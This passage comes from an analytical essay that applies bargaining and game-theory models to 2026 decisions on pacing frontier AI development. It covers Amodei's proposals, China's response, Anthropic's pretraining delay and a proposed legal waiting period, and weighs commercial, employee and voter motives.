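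China's reaction was hostile too. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and preserve American dominance. China had some reason to think so, because Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China could buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

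Amodei's plan would require China to slow down while it is behind and agree to stay behind. In the bargaining model, the weaker side signs only if it gets at least as much from the deal as it expects from racing. The plan offers China a lower risk of catastrophe, which may be enough if China thinks the risk is high. If China thinks the risk is low, it would also want something else, such as chips or a share of the profits, and some reason to believe that the United States would not abuse its lead. Both sides can fully understand the danger and still disagree about these terms. The exchange fits a commitment problem better than a misunderstanding, though a newspaper's editorial line is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept.

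The two governments nevertheless took some small steps in September. The White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and says the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

A hotline does not limit what either country builds, and a company can leave a voluntary accord when its interests change. Because states give up so little, they might agree to measures like these whether they could not bind themselves to a slower pace or did not want one. The hotline is still a reason not to take "won't happen" at face value. A government certain that there would be no serious accidents would hardly need a line for reporting them, although it might want one to keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

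### A delay without an incident

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that training was due to begin in November and would now start in January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the internal parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

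Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse, and that it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

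Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a company will slow down before it has to. Its main rivals had not stopped. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's first essay. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would have pressed on. The delay fits better with models in which a cautious developer can do some good alone, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses may still win and make the outcome safer. The delay would also make sense if Anthropic thought it had a comfortable lead.

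The delay also has less generous explanations. Anthropic's weights are its most valuable property, so it has a commercial reason to protect them better. Amodei announced the delay at the end of the month when training was due to begin, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether training would have started late anyway, for example because the company was short of chips. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the delay but might not be able to tell what caused it.

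Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except on safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. This proposed minimum is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts alone, which gives a rough measure of how much more the company would slow down if others had to do the same.

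The payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would produce such a difference, because a long wait is worthwhile only if rivals wait too. A developer in a stag hunt might also want a law, but reliable monitoring could be enough. Amodei seems to think monitoring is not enough. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". That fits a problem of commitment better than a lack of information about rivals.

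Critics suspect that the law would serve Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. The waiting period is a doubtful example of this, because it would also restrict Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems. It could still help Anthropic, though, if it burdened competitors more.

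Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. As thezvi points out, Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Hassabis answered that question with "I think so" at Davos.

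His position combines two of the explanations. He continues partly because he is optimistic that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he does not slow down further partly because his rivals would not follow. Evidence that AI was much harder to control than he thinks might persuade him to stop. An enforceable agreement might persuade him to slow down further, but by his own account it would not be a reason to halt.

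### Investors, employees and voters

The discussion so far assumes that each company is a single actor that means roughly what it says. But companies also speak to investors, and Anthropic filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale in the same period. Alberto mentions several interpretations of Amodei's September essay, including that it was a marketing ploy before the sale. An analysis from Fudan University in China similarly describes Anthropic's earlier appeals as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

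Warnings can attract investors, since a technology that could take over the internet also sounds valuable. This explains the essays well, since they took little effort to write. It explains the November hold on releases less well, because a company preparing to sell shares would normally want new products and fast growth. Investors elsewhere have not obviously asked for restraint either. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

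Employees may matter more. Over 1,300 of them signed the July letter, and they can leave for a rival. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies compete for staff partly through restraint, so a company could slow down alone and gain from it. That would make a prisoner's dilemma easier to escape than the models imply, but only for precautions that employees value and can see.

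Voters are another possible influence. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so a company that calls for a slower pace is taking a popular position and may hope to avoid harsher laws. Trump took the less popular position. Either he was sincere about China and the risks, or he cared more about some other group than about the average voter. These possibilities look the same in a model with a single American player.

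Disagreements within a company can also look like a strategy. If a safety team wins an argument one month and a product team wins the next, outsiders see a pause followed by a release. OpenAI could have made its two decisions about Astra this way, without anyone considering them together.

Anthropic's promise to extend its delay could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the company has not met its own standards by January and a rival has just released a better model, it will have a safety reason to wait and a competitive reason to start training. Further delay would be hard to explain as self-protection or publicity, especially if the embedded evaluators confirmed it. If Anthropic began training anyway, that would suggest that it holds back only while it can keep up with its rivals.
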